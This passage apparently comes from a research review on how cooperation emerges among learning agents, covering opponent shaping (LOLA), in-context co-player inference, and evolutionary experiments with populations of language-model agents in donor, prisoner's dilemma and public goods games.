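Opponent-shaping methods account for how a learner's behaviour affects what its partner learns next, whereas an ordinary learner treats its partner's current strategy as fixed. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018.

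Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the next learning step the partner would take as an ordinary learner with learning rate η. This step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a policy partly for its effect on the partner's learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners usually learn to defect.

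In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, cooperating more benefits an agent only if its partner's responsiveness is above c/b. An ordinary learner has no reason to become more responsive in order to change its partner, but a shaping agent does, because it will benefit later if the partner learns to cooperate.

Shaping can also produce extortion. Suppose b = 2 and c = 1, and an agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner earns 0.2 per round if it always cooperates and nothing if it always defects, so it learns to cooperate. The extortionist then earns 1.4, compared with 1 under mutual cooperation. But when two agents with this strategy meet, both gain by cooperating more, because each has a responsiveness of 0.6, which is above c/b.

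In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) point out drawbacks of existing methods. Those that calculate the partner's next learning step, as LOLA does, have to assume a particular learning rule, and that assumption is wrong if the partner is also a shaper. Others avoid the assumption by treating many of the partner's learning steps as one long game, but they have to divide agents into "naive" learners that update often and "meta-learners" that update slowly.

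In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues explained why mixing naive learners and meta-learners can lead to cooperation. Meta-learners can gain by extorting naive learners, which draws them away from constant defection. When two meta-learners meet, their attempts to extort each other push both towards cooperation.

### Recognising a partner during play

Weis and colleagues combined both roles in a single agent. A neural network with memory can adapt to its partner during an episode without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. This fast adaptation makes it open to extortion, as a naive learner would be. Training also changes its weights slowly across episodes, so it can learn to extort others too.

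The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. They spent half their episodes with another learning agent. In the other half, their partner followed a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from their partner's moves which kind of partner they had.

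These fixed partners do little to encourage cooperation directly. With such payoffs, only about 7% of them reward always cooperating more than always defecting in the long run. Variety therefore cannot have helped here mainly by supplying partners that reciprocate.

Weis and colleagues tested two learning methods, the standard advantage actor-critic (A2C) and their own predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game, then uses those predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that lead to higher rewards. Agents trained with either method converged to cooperation with other learning agents.

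They then ran ablations, separate experiments that removed parts of the setup. The agents ended up defecting when they trained only with another learning agent, and also when the fixed strategies remained but each agent knew from the start whom it was playing. An agent that knows this does not have to find out how its partner responds, and it can learn to defect against other learners without changing how it treats the fixed strategies.

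To trace how cooperation arises, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy and switch to a good response within the episode.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, drawing it into cooperating while taking a larger share of the reward.
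3. They trained two of these extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during an episode, and the changes to their weights then reinforced this.

The first two stages worked with both methods. In the third, the PPI agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some then fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting conditions. Weis and colleagues blame unstable training.

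Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so in principle agents could learn to defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might learn to exploit the known ending.

The agents also did not cooperate with everyone. Early in training, they mostly defected once they identified a fixed partner that did not play like tit-for-tat. This protects them from defectors, but it also suggests that they would exploit an unfamiliar partner that cooperates unconditionally. The learning agents they met had all trained with the same method, so the experiments provide little evidence of how they would treat other kinds of learners.

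### Variety, change and adaptation

Three things could explain why a mixed pool of co-players helps: the pool is varied, it keeps changing, or it makes agents adapt during play. The experiments differ in how well they separate these explanations.

| Experiment | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Clamity (Leibo and colleagues) | Crowd size shifted or stayed at 32 | The game and the learning algorithm |
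| Allelopathy (Leibo and colleagues) | One species or four | Shifting population sizes and the total number of agents |
| Population size (McKee and colleagues) | Number of agents training together | The set of levels and the learning algorithm |
| No fixed strategies (Weis and colleagues) | Whether the pool included fixed strategies | A learning partner and a network with memory |
| Known partners (Weis and colleagues) | Whether agents knew whom they were playing | The pool of partners and a network with memory |

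The best evidence that variety matters for cooperation is that agents collapsed into defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies. This comparison is cleaner for A2C than for PPI, because the PPI agents lost more than their varied partners. They normally started by learning to predict 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, which gave them early training in how strategies respond to each other. In the ablation, they learned from random sequences of moves instead.

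Variety alone was not enough, since agents that knew their partners faced the same pool and still defected. Cooperation seems to depend on having to infer a partner's strategy during play. The ablation removed this need but left the agents' memory in place, so it does not isolate the effect of being able to adapt. To isolate that effect, the experimenters would have to train agents without memory in the same mixed pool.

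None of these experiments isolates the effect of continued change in a social dilemma. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, the fixed strategies came from the same random distribution throughout, so the pool was varied but did not change over time. The learning partners did change, but they also changed in the ablations. The staged training gives some evidence that continued learning matters, because a partner exploited an agent with frozen weights, while two PPI extortionists that both kept learning came to cooperate. But this required both agents to keep learning until they cooperated, which is different from a population that never settles.

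Experimenters could test the effect of continued change directly by training two groups of agents with the same co-players. One group would meet all of them throughout training, and the other would meet them in successive waves. In the A2C results, some pairs that trained only with each other returned to defection, while agents in the mixed pool converged to cooperation. Continuing to meet varied partners may explain the difference, but the mixed-pool agents also had twice the learning rate and ten times the entropy bonus, either of which could have caused it.

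## Populations of language-model agents across generations

An agent built on a large language model can write its strategy as a sentence or a program, which a newcomer can copy or revise without training. A network trained by reinforcement stores its strategy in its weights, where another agent cannot easily read it. Researchers have used written strategies to study what happens to cooperation as agents replace one another over generations.

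### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Each population had 12 agents running on the same model. Every agent wrote a short strategy and received ten units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in pairs, and one member of each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a partner directly. Donors could see what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds back.

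The six richest agents then stayed, and six newcomers replaced the others. Each newcomer read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote a modified strategy. Each run lasted ten generations and included 66 strategies. There were five runs per model.

Cooperation grew on average only among the Claude agents, and only in three of their five runs. In those three runs, agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity. But even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the three runs where cooperation grew were also the three that started out most generous.

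GPT-4o populations became poorer over the generations in all five runs. Several Gemini populations improved for a while and then went through what Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash".

The study measured cooperation by how much the agents owned at the end, which exaggerates differences in generosity because gifts compound. If everyone always gave away half of what they had, agents would finish with about 394 units on average, compared with about 931 if they gave away 60% and 30,720 if they gave away everything.

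In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. More of the Claude runs then improved, although Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause this, or the difference may be chance, given so few runs. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than they did without the option to punish.

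The newcomers may have caused some of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In most evolutionary models, mutation favors neither more nor less cooperation, so a rise in cooperation shows that cooperative strategies were more successful. Here, a rise could also come from how a model rewrites advice. Vallinder and Hughes propose comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population, which would separate the two explanations.

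Ten generations are too few to tell whether cooperation has become a stable norm or is in the rising half of a cycle. The Gemini crashes show how misleading an even shorter experiment would have been. The experiment also did not test whether a cooperative population could withstand outsiders, because all the newcomers ran on the same model as the survivors and had read the survivors' advice.

The ranking of the three companies' models has not held up either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Across four generations of OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while in Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

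### Strategies written as programs

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned these strategies into programs. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got 0.

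Each population had 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. Before every match, each player drew a random strategy from the 25 for its attitude. After everyone had played everyone else, one player, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, was copied, and the copy replaced a randomly chosen player. This repeated until all 12 had the same attitude.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows the share of runs with the plainest prompt that ended with only aggressive players. "Noise" means each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

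| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected from chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

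Aggressive players usually did worse than chance, but noise removed much of their disadvantage. When the prompt disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation, the aggressive share for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2% to 24% in the first column and from 61% to 77% in the last. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies generally made the aggressive ones more competitive.

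These experiments cannot show whether cooperation lasts. An attitude that dies out never returns, so every run ends in a uniform population by design. Players also draw a new strategy for each match, which prevents selection among an attitude's 25 strategies. Unconditional cooperators therefore cannot gradually replace reciprocators, as they do in the cycles of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The average payoffs suggest what would happen if eliminated attitudes could return. With GPT-4o's strategies, a lone cooperative player among 11 aggressive ones would earn 1.55 per round, while the aggressive players would earn about 1.84. With four non-aggressive players, both sides would earn about 1.94. The runs with eight aggressive players therefore began almost at the tipping point, which explains why 66% of them ended in aggression. Occasional single mutants would rarely return an aggressive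 population to cooperation.

With the strategies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lone cooperative player would earn 1.89 and the aggressive majority about 1.08, so cooperation could return easily. In nine of Zúñiga Bolívar's 12 combinations of model and prompt, when there was no noise, cooperative players earned more than aggressive ones whether their opponent was cooperative or aggressive. When aggression still won in those combinations, chance was a major factor because the population was only 12.

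### Two thousand generations with mutation

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* and let eliminated types return. They simulated 512 users, who each chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or collective. The models had written 512 strategies in advance for each combination of model and instruction in each game.

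The users played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. They saw how many group members had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so they could not single out defectors. After each generation, a user compared payoffs with a random peer and was somewhat more likely to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had done better. The model and the instruction each also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random, which introduced two or three mutations per generation. Each combination of game and group size had 100 runs of 2,000 generations.

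The next table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk (a disaster strikes unless half contribute) | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
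| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The public goods game had a multiplier of 2, so players got back half of each unit they contributed in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Chance differences between small groups also favoured collective users, as they favour cooperators in the voluntary public goods game.

Two thousand generations should be enough to reveal a tendency, and mutation kept disturbing each population. But averaging over 100 runs can hide cycles that are out of step, as it did across the groups of students in the volunteering experiment. Plots of individual runs would show whether an average of 40% collective users reflects a steady mixture or long swings between extremes.

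The mutants all came from the original six combinations of model and instruction. A user who copied a successful peer received a new strategy from the shared pool instead of the peer's own, so a particularly good strategy could not spread and nobody could improve on it. The simulation shows which instructions users would drift towards, but it leaves out the rewriting that Vallinder and Hughes studied.

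### Strategies that models choose by themselves

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked five models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, using neutral labels for cooperation and defection. They inferred a complete strategy for each model from its answers, but did not simulate generations.

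GPT-4o played grim trigger, Llama 3.3 70B played a version of generous tit-for-tat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to win-stay lose-shift. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, which defects only in the round after a partner has exploited it. GPT-5's strategy fell between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift.

In a game that never ends, all five strategies were "partner" strategies. A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only the strategies from GPT-4o and Llama were still partners.

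Forgiver has the label but little protection against defectors. A permanent defector alternately earns 5 and 1 against it, for an average of 3 per round, which is also what Forgivers earn from each other. If the game may end, the defector does slightly better because the 5 comes first. With a 1% chance of ending after each round, it averages 3.01. Even in an endless game, defectors average 1 against each other, while a Forgiver averages only 0.5 against them. Defectors therefore have the advantage once there are two of them, and they don't need the second kind of mutant that an indirect invasion requires.

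The models' cooperation also depended on the instructions. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to constant defection, except that GPT-5 and Llama did not always defect on the opening move. When the models were told that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the final round. A newcomer that also defected in the final round could exploit the other four.

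### Reputation as a remedy

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that many recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. Reputation could help, because it gives agents something to lose even when they will not meet the same partner again.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a system called RepuNet on 20 GPT-4o mini agents. Some agents initially preferred the common good and others their own gain. After each encounter, an agent described its partner's reputation in words and scored it from −1 to 1. It could also pass on gossip, and it decided whether to keep the partner as a contact. The experiment had five runs of each of three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement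 to share the proceeds.

Ren and colleagues also removed parts of the system. The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents' own records of their partners clearly mattered more than gossip. This may be partly because about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it seldom warned agents about free riders. Agents also used reputations to choose their contacts, and cooperative agents gradually formed clusters that excluded defectors. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from this exclusion and how much from agents protecting their own reputations.

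The evidence that cooperation would last is weaker. Each experiment ended once the cooperation rate stabilised, so it could not have detected a later collapse. The same 20 agents took part throughout, so no newcomers arrived without a reputation or with different standards for judging one.

Different models in a mixed population might well judge cooperation differently. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to judge more than 40,000 fictitious decisions. A 2025 version of the study reported that models agreed on how to judge cooperation with someone in good standing but differed on how to judge cooperation with someone in bad standing. In the study's evolutionary model, such differences could greatly change how common cooperation became. Norms usually need judgements about how people treat those in bad standing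 in order to punish defectors without also condemning those who punish them.

Agents can also fail for reasons that reputation would not fix. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes societies of agents that harvest a resource, punish one another and propose norms. Societies of smaller models collapsed early whether the agents began as altruists or egoists. With more time to adapt, some altruistic groups harvested too little and starved.

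### Are the agents too alike to explore?

A population can escape defection only if an agent tries a different strategy. Copies of one model have learned from the same texts, including a large literature on tit-for-tat, so they may keep proposing the same few ideas. In the 2025 experiment, Willis and colleagues noticed that both models relied on familiar game theory even when the prompt disguised the game. The models' "neutral" and "cooperative" strategies behaved almost identically.

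Zúñiga Bolívar measured variety by sorting the strategies for each attitude into ten bins according to how often they cooperated. With the plainest prompt, the strategies were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 1.2 to 1.9 bins. Prompting a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies raised this to as much as 5.4 bins, so some of the sameness comes from the prompt.

In the experiment with 512 users, Willis and colleagues compared how strategies responded to 5,461 possible histories. The collective strategies for the public goods game were on average 1.3 times as far apart as random points would be. This doesn't show that there were many different strategies, because a set in which half always cooperate and half always defect would score about 1.2. A second measure, the effective number of independent ways in which strategies differed, was only between 2.2 and 4.9. The games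 may partly explain this low number, since players saw little more than a count of cooperators. A comparison with programs written by people would show how much of it is due to the models.

Different wording is also weak evidence of different behaviour, as the programs in Digital Red Queen showed. Agents can keep changing their moves without exploring anything. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that agents responded less than people to what others did, and often fell into a two-step cycle that they generated themselves.

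Mixing models from different companies would add variety. In Affonso's tests, the models behaved similarly in pure coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. However, the populations of 512 users mixed three companies' models and still became mostly selfish in groups of 64.
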